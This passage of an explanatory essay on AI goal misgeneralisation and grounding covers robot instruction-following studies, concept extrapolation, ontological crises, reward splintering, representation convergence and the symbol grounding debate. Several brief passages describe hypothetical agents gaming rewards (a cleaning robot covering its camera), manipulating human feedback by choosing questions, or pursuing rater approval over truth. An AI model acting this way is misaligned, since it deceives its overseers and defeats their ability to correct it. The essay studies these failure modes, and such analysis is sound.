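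*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) comes closest to repeating the cats and dogs case with robots. When only the instruction identified the task, a robot policy followed it 97% of the time. When the layout had also identified the task during training, a policy with the same architecture followed a changed instruction 0% of the time. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene scored 98% on the first and 0% on the second, so it could follow instructions but had learned to do so only where the layout didn't identify the task. Conversely, a visual tag that identified the task in every training picture had no influence on a policy that could already fit the data using language.

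These results are not uniform. In the same test, π0.5 obeyed 28% of the changed instructions and completed neither task 42% of the time. But the results fit the idea that training does little to make a model use a second clue when the first is enough. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded at 44.6% of household tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them, so training on those tasks could hardly have taught the second model much about the words.

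Ordinary benchmark scores can also count the wrong behavior as success. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers replaced every LIBERO instruction with a generic command such as "do something". The model π0 still completed the original task 26.25% of the time, and an added steering method raised this to 62.5%. The benchmark counts this as robustness, but a robot that fetches the salad dressing when told to "do something" is guessing from the scene. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) measures two kinds of robustness separately. The model with the best average under LIBERO-Plus's mostly visual disturbances ranked only fourth when the instructions were reworded.

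Retraining helps, but so far it works less well as more tasks are added. Hou and Zhao raised success on a single new task from 3.75% to 90% by training on it. With five new tasks and one old one, success on the new tasks was 28%, and it fell to 4% when they added the rest of the official tasks. Fang and colleagues changed how the model chose its movements without retraining it. They computed the movement it would make with the instruction and the one suggested by the scene alone, then exaggerated the difference. Success at new instructions remained low, though it rose from 13.2% to 21.7% for π0.5.

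In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots use advice on how to do a task. After a robot failed, another model watched the video and wrote a correction. Three general-purpose robot models recovered from 12.8% of their failures with the correction, 11.8% with a version that reversed its advice, and 28.2% when they just tried again with different random choices. Park and colleagues suggest that the sentence given to the robot may serve mainly to identify the task, because each training episode has one sentence for all its movements. If so, "put the carrot on the plate" works for the robot much like a task number.

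They tested this by writing separate descriptions for different parts of each demonstration. Robots trained on these descriptions moved in the direction a correction specified about 84% of the time, compared with 53% for ordinary training and 50% for chance. The demonstrations were the same, so the new descriptions alone had made the robots more responsive to language. However, the robots' success at whole tasks did not consistently improve, and none could reliably follow harder instructions, such as taking a given path around a transparent barrier.

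### Keeping more than one reading

Each of these systems acted on one interpretation of its training. Armstrong proposes that an agent should notice that several are possible. He calls the general aim concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines this as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from a narrow context to a more general one. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, two of the paper's four authors, work at Aligned AI, which owns an algorithm for doing this.

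One of their examples is a medical program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to detect the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. This made it useless for finding patients who still needed treatment. A program using Armstrong's method would form both hypotheses, "collapsed lung" and "chest drain", and look for X-rays for which the two give different answers. It would then ask a doctor about one of those X-rays, or act in a way that is acceptable under both hypotheses.

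The difficulty is choosing which hypotheses to form. On AXRP, Armstrong describes a training set of pictures that each show either a 0 above a 0 or a 1 above a 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could use hundreds, including the upper left curve of either zero. The program needs to see unlabelled pictures of a 0 above a 1 to learn that the top and bottom digits can differ, and that it should therefore keep the hypotheses based on those two features.

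Acting cautiously can be as simple as averaging the readings. Suppose a paperclip agent has seen only shiny steel clips, and cannot tell whether its goal is things that hold paper or shiny things. It has three plans:

| Plan | Score if the goal is holding paper | Score if the goal is shininess | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 plastic clips | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 steel washers | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 70 steel clips | 70 | 70 | 70 |

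The agent makes steel clips, which are fine either way. If it could ask, it would score 100 whatever the answer, so asking is worthwhile as long as the delay or expense takes off no more than 30 points. But averaging doesn't always favor the cautious plan. If the same steel could make 200 washers, they would average 100 points and the agent would make them, even though they are worthless if the designer wanted to hold paper. Comparing plans by their worse score would avoid this, though an agent with many readings might then find that every plan is bad on at least one of them.

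The main test is the CoinRun experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, which Aligned AI ran using its proprietary algorithm. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without reward, and recorded what it saw. The algorithm used these recordings to produce two candidate goals, which matched "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin". An agent that maximised the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of new levels. In another version, a person looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the coin. The agent then trained further on that goal and got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent.

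This is a good result for a single human choice, and the agent turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind. But the paper's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, overstates this, because the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins in one game. The algorithm is also proprietary, so other researchers can learn little from the paper about how it reached the two candidate goals. One human answer was enough because there were only two candidates. Choosing among the 64 rules for indoor cats and outdoor dogs could take six yes-or-no answers, and a real goal may have far more features that happened to go together in training.

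Armstrong says no theory shows that the method must work or that it must fail, and he can construct cases where there are too many interpretations and a wrong choice would be too harmful. He also expects an agent trained on videos of happy people to find that "make videos like these" fits its data best. He hopes "make people happy" will be among the next simplest interpretations, so that someone can rule out the first and pick the second.

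The agent also encounters an ambiguous case before acting on it, so it could ask for help then. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention work from 2024 on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and accept a penalty to ask an expert what to do. Asking is more useful when nobody can collect pictures in advance, provided the expert knows the answer. One of Armstrong's favourite successful extrapolations is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which went well beyond what the writers of that phrase intended, so an agent that asked them would probably have got the wrong answer.

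## Whether a grounded goal survives a change in the agent's picture of the world

A goal can become unclear when a new case comes up, as when a network trained on black cats and white dogs has to classify a white cat, though the network still describes pictures in the same terms. A goal can also become unclear when nothing outside the agent has changed, because the agent has started to describe the world in new terms. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches from classical to quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent cannot plan until it has worked out what its goal means in the new ontology.

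A goal about sensory data would avoid the crisis, because a thermometer sends the same kind of signal whatever the agent believes about atoms. De Blanc rejects this option, partly because the agent might manipulate the signal, as the cleaning robot did by covering its camera.

Totschnig doubts that anyone could predict how an agent would reinterpret its goal after its picture of the world changed. De Blanc wanted to give the agent a definite rule for reinterpreting the goal.

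### Translating a goal between two models

De Blanc's method is for small models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent senses something. For each action *x*, a table *T*<sup>x</sup> gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, *A*, gives the probability of each sensation in each state.

The agent begins with an old model, *O*<sub>0</sub>, in which its designer has given every state a utility. It then finds that a new model, *O*<sub>1</sub>, is more accurate. The method has four steps:

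1. Choose a map φ that assigns each new state to an old one, or divides it between several old ones with probabilities.
2. Choose a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. It need not exactly reverse the first.
3. Adjust both maps until each model can imitate the other as closely as possible.
4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it.

To imitate the new model, the agent translates a new state into the old model, works out the effect of an action there and translates the result back. This should match what the new model itself predicts. The two models should also predict the same sensations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by a Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and looks for the maps that minimise

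$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

The translation doesn't use the names of the states, so a programmer could rename any of them G0037 without affecting the result. It relies on the pattern of transitions and on the agent's actions and sensations, which de Blanc assumes stay the same in both models. This is structural grounding with a few fixed links, which help rule out wrong translations. If both ends of a corridor looked alike, and the translation could exchange "left" with "right", a mirror image would fit just as well and could send the agent to the wrong end.

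His example is a corridor that the agent believes has four squares. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best maps that de Blanc's program found give these results, with a second goal added for comparison:

| New square | Old square under φ | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
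|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the method gives the intuitive answer, which is to stand at the right end. The second goal is harder because old square 3 was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end, and in the new corridor these are different squares. The method favors new square 4, which is one step from the right end. If the designer had chosen old square 3 because there was a power socket two steps from the left end, the agent would now stand in the wrong place.

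The value of 0.496 is also fairly arbitrary. It makes the agent treat the middle square as about as good as an even chance of reaching square 4. Nothing in the original goal supports this, since the designer never considered a square that was only partly the right one.

De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. That is true of the end squares, but the middle square returns to itself only 27.6% of the time. His program searched by making small improvements until none helped. It stopped at several different solutions, and he reports the best from ten runs. An agent whose search ended at a worse solution might give its goal a different meaning. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models, so it is best read as showing that the problem can be stated precisely.

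### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong studies a broader problem he calls model splintering. On AXRP, he explained that it happens when the features or concepts a goal is built on break down, as when the ether disappeared from physics. He wants to understand the move from one imperfect model to another without first finding a perfect one. An idealised agent like AIXI would shift probability from programs that predict classical observations to programs that predict quantum ones, and nothing in its calculations would mark that shift as a threat to its goal.

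In his formal account, a model has three parts:

$$M=(F,E,Q)$$

*F* is a set of features, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. *E* is the set of environments in which the model is meant to work, and *Q* gives the probability of some features given others. A refinement is a new model that covers all the old environments and is better in some way, usually simpler or more accurate. For example, the van der Waals equation refines the ideal gas law, which treats all gases alike, by adding a feature for the space that a gas's molecules take up. "A litre of gas" then becomes a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on.

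A map *g* takes each of these new environments back to the old one it came from. A refactoring of the old reward *R* is any reward *R\** on the new features that agrees with *R* wherever the old model applied:

$$R^*(e^*)=R(g(e^*))$$

There may be many such rewards. Armstrong shows this with two kinds of object that Yudkowsky invented. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and do not glow in the dark. Bleggs are furred blue eggs that contain vanadium and do glow. Suppose an agent has seen only these, and its reward is the number of red things. It then refines its model to include texture as well as colour. For any number *q* between 0 and 1, the reward

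$$R_q=q\cdot\text{red}+(1-q)\cdot\text{smooth}$$

is a refactoring of the old one. Ten ordinary rubes are both red and smooth, so they score 10*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 for every *q*, and ten bleggs always score 0. But ten furred red eggs score 10*q*, which could be anything from 0 to 10. The reward splinters, because refactorings that agreed about every old case disagree about a new one.

Some of the weights can even be negative, as long as they all add up to one. In Armstrong's example, a reward adds 1 for a cube, ½ for being smooth and ½ for not glowing, then subtracts 1 for being red. An ordinary rube still scores 1. An agent that can see only that an ordinary object is red can infer its other features and score it correctly, so nobody would notice a problem. But ten furred red eggs that do not glow would score −5 in total, and the agent would have a reason to get rid of them.

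Armstrong recognises that this definition of splintering is too sensitive, because one could always invent a reward that counts every red object except one particular rube, much like Goodman's "grue". He therefore considers only natural refactorings, those with a simple definition. A reward splinters if it has no natural refactoring, or has several that differ substantially. He admits that "simple" and "substantially" are vague, and that whether a reward splinters depends on which features the agent uses.

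Naturalness can also exclude the right answer. One reader imagined a factory manager who keeps a single rube in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave that rube alone, but a preference for simplicity would rule out an exception for one object.

The order in which an agent learns can also matter. If it first applies "count red things" to a wider world and only later starts to represent shape, it can naturally keep counting red things. If it starts to represent shape as it enters the wider world, its old reward could have been for counting red things or for counting cubes. Armstrong concludes that an agent should check each new model against the one it had in training, because a series of reasonable steps can hide an ambiguity that was there from the start.

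### More features to keep, and more to come apart

An agent that knows rubes only as "red" has very little basis for deciding whether a furred red egg is a rube. An agent that also knew the texture, shape, glow and metal content of rubes and bleggs could notice that the egg matches rubes in some ways and bleggs in others. Richer grounding therefore helps the agent detect that its goal has become unclear.

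It can also protect things that the designer forgot to mention. An agent that learns to tell happy people from sad people might replace everyone with smiling robots. Its training included no robots, so its reward never had to distinguish them from people. Armstrong suggests penalising outcomes whose features would have been very improbable in training, for instance by including log *Q*(*e*) in the reward. The agent would then preserve features that never varied in training, such as having a brain, as well as those that distinguished happy people from sad ones.

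He applies similar reasoning to Yudkowsky's story in which someone asks a machine to get their mother out of a burning building, and an explosion throws her body clear. In examples of mothers outside buildings, the mothers would usually be alive, breathing and free from pain. An agent that tried to keep all these features together would not use an explosion.

But preserving every feature of the training data would make most goals impossible. All the training took place before a certain date, so the agent might object to any later date. If everyone in the training set shared some feature, the agent would penalise people who lacked it. The designer has to say which features may vary, and Armstrong expects each feature allowed to vary to create more ways for things to go wrong.

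Extra features give a goal more structure to rely on, but also more ways to fail. They increase the number of goals that fit the training data, as they did with the indoor cats and outdoor dogs. If objects have five two-valued features and the training data contains only rubes and bleggs, about a billion goals fit, though most of them would be contrived.

*Reward splintering for AI design* treats happiness as a bundle of this kind, made up of smiles, a sense of well-being, certain chemicals in the brain and a tendency to say "I am happy". People with frozen face muscles can be happy without smiling, and a short program can print "I am happy" forever. How to classify people who cannot form new memories is less clear. A psychologist who puts them in a separate category may only be improving a description, but an agent whose goal is happiness may, after doing the same, become willing to sacrifice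 their well-being to its other goals.

The same post distinguishes a concept splintering from a reward splintering. Suppose an agent earns a reward when people click "I'm happy with that interaction", and later learns to recognise smiles. If the people who click are always the people who smile, it doesn't matter which of the two the goal was about until bored people start clicking at random. The post suggests measuring this by comparing how much the agent could achieve under each candidate reward separately with how much it could achieve under their weighted average. For example, suppose one candidate rewards red things and the other rewards smooth things. If the agent can make either ten red furry things or ten smooth blue things, it can score 10 under each candidate but only 5 under an equal mixture. If it can make ten rubes, which are both red and smooth, all three scores are 10 and there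 is no conflict.

Learning more can also bring a splintered goal back together. An agent that has to make people happy and enforce the law will not know what to do when the two conflict. It might later find that its programmers' approval explains both goals, and use that approval to settle new cases. The agent could still be wrong, because "whatever my programmers approve of" is itself a bundle that could splinter.

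The obvious responses are to act cautiously and to ask people, and both are central to concept extrapolation. *Reward splintering for AI design* warns that a sufficiently capable agent could predict how people would answer each possible question, and so choose its own reward by choosing which question to ask. People could label some questions as manipulative, but eventually the agent could predict and influence those labels too. It would then have to rely on its own judgement, and the only safeguard the post offers is extra caution.

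### Does better compression simplify the goal?

Richard Ngo, who proposed goal-models, has also set out an argument that an agent's goal would change in a particular direction as its ontology improved. He offered it as a reconstruction of Yudkowsky's views and did not claim to endorse it. It has three premises:

1. As agents become more intelligent, they compress their representations of the world, as a scientist replaces many observations with one law.
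2. The simplest goals to represent have few boundaries, and an agent can score them by adding up many separate parts.
3. This compression continues as agents become more intelligent, and it affects goals as well as beliefs.

The agent would therefore fill the universe with some small pattern that means nothing to people, which Ngo calls a squiggle. Its goal would gradually change from "make things that hold paper together without piercing it" to something like "make as many molecules of this shape as possible". Ngo compares this to people who start out valuing honesty, dignity and pleasure, then decide after much philosophical reflection that only pleasure matters.

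One commenter replied that the argument confuses a simpler description of a goal with a simpler goal. A program that has to choose a number from 1 to 10 might have the goal of choosing 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. When it learns the concept "even", it can describe its goal in one word, but it will still accept the same numbers. On this view, a better ontology shortens the description of a goal but leaves the goal mostly unchanged, though a few parts of it may make no sense in the new ontology.

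Ngo answered with examples of goals that translate less neatly. Someone who believes the Earth is flat might want to reach its edge. To represent that goal after learning the Earth is round, they would have to imagine a world with different physics and a conspiracy to fake every photograph from space. It would be much simpler to replace the goal with going into space, or to the poles. A goal about "air" is easier to translate, but still awkward. Air is about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon, and someone would have to decide how to treat slightly different mixtures. An agent might find it simpler to care about gases in general, until it discovered that "gas" has unclear boundaries too.

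Both examples are sound, but they describe different situations. "Even" fits the old goal exactly, so the agent can use a shorter description without changing its goal. No simple modern concept fits "air" exactly, so the agent must either keep a complicated translation or change its goal. In Armstrong's terms, combining the old reward with the map *g* always gives a refactoring for old cases, and the dispute is about whether the agent would keep using it. De Blanc's agent would, because its programmers gave it a translation procedure. Ngo's worry is more plausible for a trained network, where nobody has written down the translation or designed the network to keep it.

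Other commenters disputed the conclusion. One pointed out that more intelligent creatures also represent things that less intelligent ones don't. A dog's goals seem more complicated than a paramecium's, and the mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people cannot understand. Another objected that "compressed" had two meanings. A network compresses a photograph when it reduces thousands of pixels to the single feature "dog", but the network itself may be very complicated, so a goal that is short when stated in such features may not be simple.

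Ngo accepted part of this in a follow-up. A park ranger who learns the theory of evolution could in principle forget many facts about animals and work them out again, but remembering them is more useful. Intelligence might therefore make representations better organised without making them smaller overall. He still expects some of the same pressure to apply to goals. An agent that pursues a goal very hard will keep running into borderline cases, and if it decides each one arbitrarily, its goal will become a long list of exceptions.

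That seems right, but it supports only a tendency towards tidier goals, which is much weaker than a tendency towards squiggles. As another commenter noted, an agent might also make tiny objects to score more points from the same material. Petersen's agent could make its 20-nanometre paperclips for this reason, without having simplified its goal.

### When concepts are guaranteed to translate

These disputes would matter less if agents that learned about the same world tended to arrive at the same concepts. A designer's "paperclip" would then have a counterpart in each of the agent's later ontologies. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove under what conditions one agent can be sure that such a counterpart exists.

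They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, but may explain them with different concepts. Each agent's concepts must account for everything the two parts have in common. Alice wants to know that her concept Λ can be worked out from Bob's, whatever Bob's turn out to be. The theorem is that she can be sure of this if and only if Λ meets two conditions:

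$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

The first, called mediation, means that once Alice knows Λ, she can learn nothing more about either part from the other. The second, redundancy, means that she can work out Λ from either part alone. Temperature comes close to meeting both. If a gas in a container is in equilibrium, measuring any fair-sized chunk gives the temperature of the whole, and two well-separated chunks have almost nothing else in common.

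Each chunk reveals the temperature, so the chunks have it in common. Bob's concepts must account for everything the chunks have in common, so they must contain the temperature in some form. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use the complete state of one chunk as his concept, and Alice's concept would then have to be recoverable from that chunk alone.

This result gives a more hopeful answer to de Blanc's example. An agent that replaced its theory of atoms might lose its old definition of temperature, but a new theory that explained the same measurements would still have to contain temperature somewhere. The result also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met, so the agents do not need perfect concepts.

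Paperclips might qualify as well. If the same machine makes two boxes of 500 clips, either box reveals the design almost exactly. For someone who knows the design, the small flaws in one box barely help predict those in the other. Even an agent with a very strange picture of the world would need something equivalent to the design to predict both boxes. But the boxes don't show why anyone wanted the clips, or whether they would still count as paperclips in a world without paper.

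The guarantee holds only if the agents already agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. It also requires a natural latent, and many pairs of things don't have even an approximate one. Temperature has one because a gas is so uniform, but "a worthwhile life" probably doesn't.

### Do trained models converge?

Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of minds to use natural latents where they exist, but only as an intuition. Competence alone doesn't show that a mind uses them. Richens and colleagues proved that the environment's real dynamics can be recovered from a capable agent's choices, so two capable agents must roughly agree about what leads to what, but they could still store that knowledge in different concepts.

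The best-known evidence that models' internal representations converge comes from Minyoung Huh and colleagues. In 2024, they found that the representations of vision models and language models became more alike as the models became more capable. They suggested that the models were approaching a shared picture of reality, and called this idea the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of this was an artefact. Some measures give wide networks a positive similarity score even when their representations are unrelated. Deep networks also have more layers to compare, so reporting the best match favours them. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by randomly shuffling which text went with which image and measuring how high the scores rose by chance.

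The tests covered 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching texts. The correlation between a language model's capability and a standard measure of overall similarity was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. Another measure counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other. The correlation between capability and this overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models increasingly match vision models in which items are neighbours, though not in how far apart the items are.

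Gröger and colleagues concluded that convergence is local, but You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, think that comparison changed two things at once. The local measure used only which items were related, whereas the global ones also depended on distances or similar quantities. You, Jang and colleagues therefore built a global measure that compares only which items are linked. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also tended to rise with capability after the correction. When they also required the shared links to match in length, agreement fell at both scales, and the upward trend flattened as the requirement became stricter.

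This supports structural grounding, because different models seem to learn partly the same pattern of relations. It helps less with borderline cases. Two models could both represent a plastic clip as the nearest thing to a steel one, and still differ on whether it is near enough to count as a paperclip.

Shared representations may not lead to shared decisions, either. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the main group of 14 models averaged 0.875 in the layers before a model's eventual success or failure became detectable, and 0.274 in the layers after. Except in mathematics, the models were also more alike on problems most of them got wrong than on problems most got right.

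Those figures need some caution, because Usama and Chang used one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated. Usama and Chang also report that networks with random weights scored 0.864 with each other, while trained ones scored 0.612, so a high score on this measure is poor evidence that models have learned the same thing. The sharp drop between early and late layers is harder to attribute to the measure, and it suggests that agents with similar concepts may not apply a goal in the same way.

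*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is also no agreement about what the models are converging towards, which might be the structure of the world or just the habits of the people who wrote the training data. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility. Concepts that people tend to mention together formed clear clusters in three of the four models tested, but true synonyms did so in only one. If the models had converged on meanings, the synonyms should have done at least as well. Models whose representations match because they were trained on similar texts may diverge once they form concepts that no text describes, which is when an agent would most need to translate its old goal into new concepts.

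## Whether a goal stated in words is a bare symbol to a language model

Most people who give an agent a goal today type a sentence, such as "make paperclips", to a language model, which is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text. The model plans, writes programs or operates other software in response. They don't write code for the goal or define "paperclip".

Before a language model processes a goal stated in words, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers, including these vectors, to make the correct token more probable. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so the vector for "paperclip" should be closer to the one for "stapler" than to the one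 for "hamburger".

Consistent renaming is harmless in a language model, as it was in the paperclip program. Suppose an engineer swapped the codes for "paperclip" and "stapler" throughout the training text and in everything that passes between the model and its users. The network would learn the same relations under different codes, and users would notice no difference. But if a user simply typed G0037 instead of "paperclip", the model would not know what to make, so the word seems to matter more than it did in the paperclip program. It differs from a bare symbol because it has a learned place among many thousands of other tokens, which is structural grounding. People disagree about whether it has anything more.

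### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem, because language models compute with vectors and Harnad's original problem was about symbols. Of the five kinds of grounding they distinguish, four only connect representations to other representations. For example, MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, used stored rules to suggest a diagnosis, but those rules were also made of symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière think only referential grounding, which connects representations to the world, can solve the problem.

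A thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller makes it seem unlikely that a text model could have this kind of grounding. Two castaways on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Its replies about coconuts may be sensible, but it seems to mean nothing by them, because it has never encountered a coconut.

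Coelho Mollo and Millière respond by imagining a brain implant that records everything a person senses and does. Engineers fit it to millions of people at birth, then train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would link "football" to the sight of the pitch and the movement of kicking, so its words would have as much sensory grounding as anyone could want. Yet it would have learned only from records of other people's contact with the world, as a language model does. They conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding.

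Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider whether a model's internal structure could be enough to give its words a reference. After seeing some colour names paired with the amounts of red, green and blue that produce them on a screen, GPT-3, an early text-only model, could give reasonable amounts for other colour names. It did something similar with directions in a small grid made of text characters, even when the experimenters rotated the grid. So the relations between its words partly matched the relations between colours and between places. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept Newman's objection that such matches are too easy to find to give words a reference on their own. They make a possible exception for "and", "or" and similar words, whose meaning may consist entirely of how they combine statements.

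Patterns in text can still be evidence of what the words refer to. In his 2020 essay about the Linear A encyclopaedia, Armstrong imagines a language in which "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal, and "snark" seems to mean fur. If texts that mention gavagai almost always mention snark too, a gavagai is probably a rabbit. This inference works because the writers had experience with rabbits. But if they had seen only white rabbits, "gavagai" could mean "white rabbit", or it could mean "rabbit" and the writers could believe that all rabbits are white. The texts would probably look the same either way.

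Coelho Mollo and Millière still need to show that the model's states carry information about the world and have the function of doing so. They support the first claim by appealing to testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because they got their words, directly or indirectly, from people who have. On their view, a language model gets its words in the same way.

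A function involving the world is harder to find, because a model trained only to predict text succeeds or fails by whether it predicts the right token. Coelho Mollo and Millière find one in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers by standards such as truthfulness, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that would rank highly. A false answer about the world then fails at something the model was trained to do. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a few worked examples in a prompt can also set such a standard, but only while the model is using that prompt.

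This account has the same problem as the cleaning robot's camera. The rankers can reward only what they believe to be true. If they all thought the Great Wall of China was visible from the Moon, training would favour saying so. The model's function might therefore be to produce answers that people rank highly, just as the robot's goal was to produce an image of a clean room. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have the function of representing something and still often get it wrong, as prey animals do when they flee from nothing. That explains how errors are possible, but not which of the two functions the training selected.

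*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a different objection. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything, so it is unclear what referential grounding achieves. For someone setting a goal, it would achieve quite a lot. If the model's word "paperclip" refers to paperclips, the model can be wrong about them and correct its mistakes, whether or not it has any conscious experience of understanding the word. Whether the model was motivated to make paperclips would be a separate question.

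### Harnad on learning from words alone

Harnad thinks that testimony cannot help a learner who has nothing else, because definitions can only pass on grounding that some words already have. *Language writ large* (Harnad, 2025), a written dialogue with the model GPT-4, applies this point to language models. A person who hears that uranium is a heavy metal can understand it because they have lifted heavy things and handled metal. A text model has no grounded words to start from, so in his view it lacks both direct and indirect grounding. It can still explain a new word to a person, much as a dictionary can, because the person's own words are already grounded.

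The number of words that need direct grounding may be small. Harnad and his colleagues treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. They looked for the smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others through definitions alone. There are many such sets, each with about 1,000 words. They all lie within the part of the dictionary, about a tenth, that is left after repeatedly removing words that the remaining ones can define. Words like "if" do not count, because they have a use but don't refer to anything.

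This makes the gap between a text model and a grounded one look smaller than Harnad suggests, since connecting a thousand well-chosen words to the things they refer to might ground all the rest. But Harnad wants the system to be able to recognise and deal with the things themselves as a person can, so he would not accept a thousand labelled photographs. Attaching a language model to a robot arm doesn't guarantee that ability either, as the robots that ignored their instructions showed.

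Harnad also uses Searle's Chinese room to separate text models from robots. Searle could carry out a text program by hand without understanding Chinese, but he could not become a robot by following rules, because seeing and grasping also require the right physical parts. Nunes and Antunes reply that it matters where the rules come from. If the program exactly simulates someone who speaks Chinese, the man following the rules is only one part of the system, and his ignorance is no evidence that the simulated speaker doesn't understand. This is a good reply to Searle, but it only partly supports language models. A language model has text written by many people who lived among the things their words describe, but it lacks the simulated speaker's memories of such a life.

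The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether referring to something requires being able to recognise it. An office manager can order a replacement fuser for the printer without being able to pick one out from a box of parts. Her order is about fusers because it reaches people who can. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that all of a model's words for ordinary things could work this way, while Harnad thinks only some of a speaker's words can. His principle fits how people learn, and the uranium example doesn't refute it, because everyone who talks about uranium has had contact with something. But a goal given to a text model may still be about something, because the model's output, like the manager's order, may pass to people or machines that can find the right objects. An agent acting without them would have nobody to correct it if it picked up the wrong part.

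### What models miss about a flower

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, the psychologist Qihui Xu and her colleagues (2025) measured how much of people's concepts a model can recover from text. They compared ratings of about 4,442 words by people and by four models. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. The models received the same instructions as the people.

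Of the 18 scales, seven measured qualities not tied to particular senses or movements, such as how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is and how easy it is to imagine. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, such as smell. The other five measured how much they experience it through actions of a part of the body, such as the hands or the torso.

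Because people also disagree with one another, Xu and colleagues compared the match between a model and a person with the match between two people. This table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse:

| Model | Training | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
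| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Movement was the hardest area overall. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because people write less about how they move than about how things look, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body.

An earlier version of the paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), shows how large some of the differences were. On a measure where 1 means that a model ranked the words exactly as people did, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored above 0.9 for pleasantness. For experience through the feet and legs, GPT-3.5 scored 0.38 and GPT-4 0.58. GPT-4's largest gains over GPT-3.5 were on visual experience, from 0.27 to 0.76, and on how easy something is to imagine, from 0.26 to 0.91.

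To see whether training on images could explain such gains, Xu and colleagues calculated how closely each scale was related to vision in people's ratings. The more closely a scale was related to vision, the more the image-trained models tended to improve on their text-only counterparts. This relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement for the OpenAI pair and about 26% for the Google pair. The image-trained models also improved on touch, perhaps because people can often see what something would feel like.

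That is good evidence that images help, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differed in many other ways. Gemini's training included images and video, and it still failed to match people on any of the sensory scales. All four models are also old, so the scores themselves are probably a poor guide to current models.

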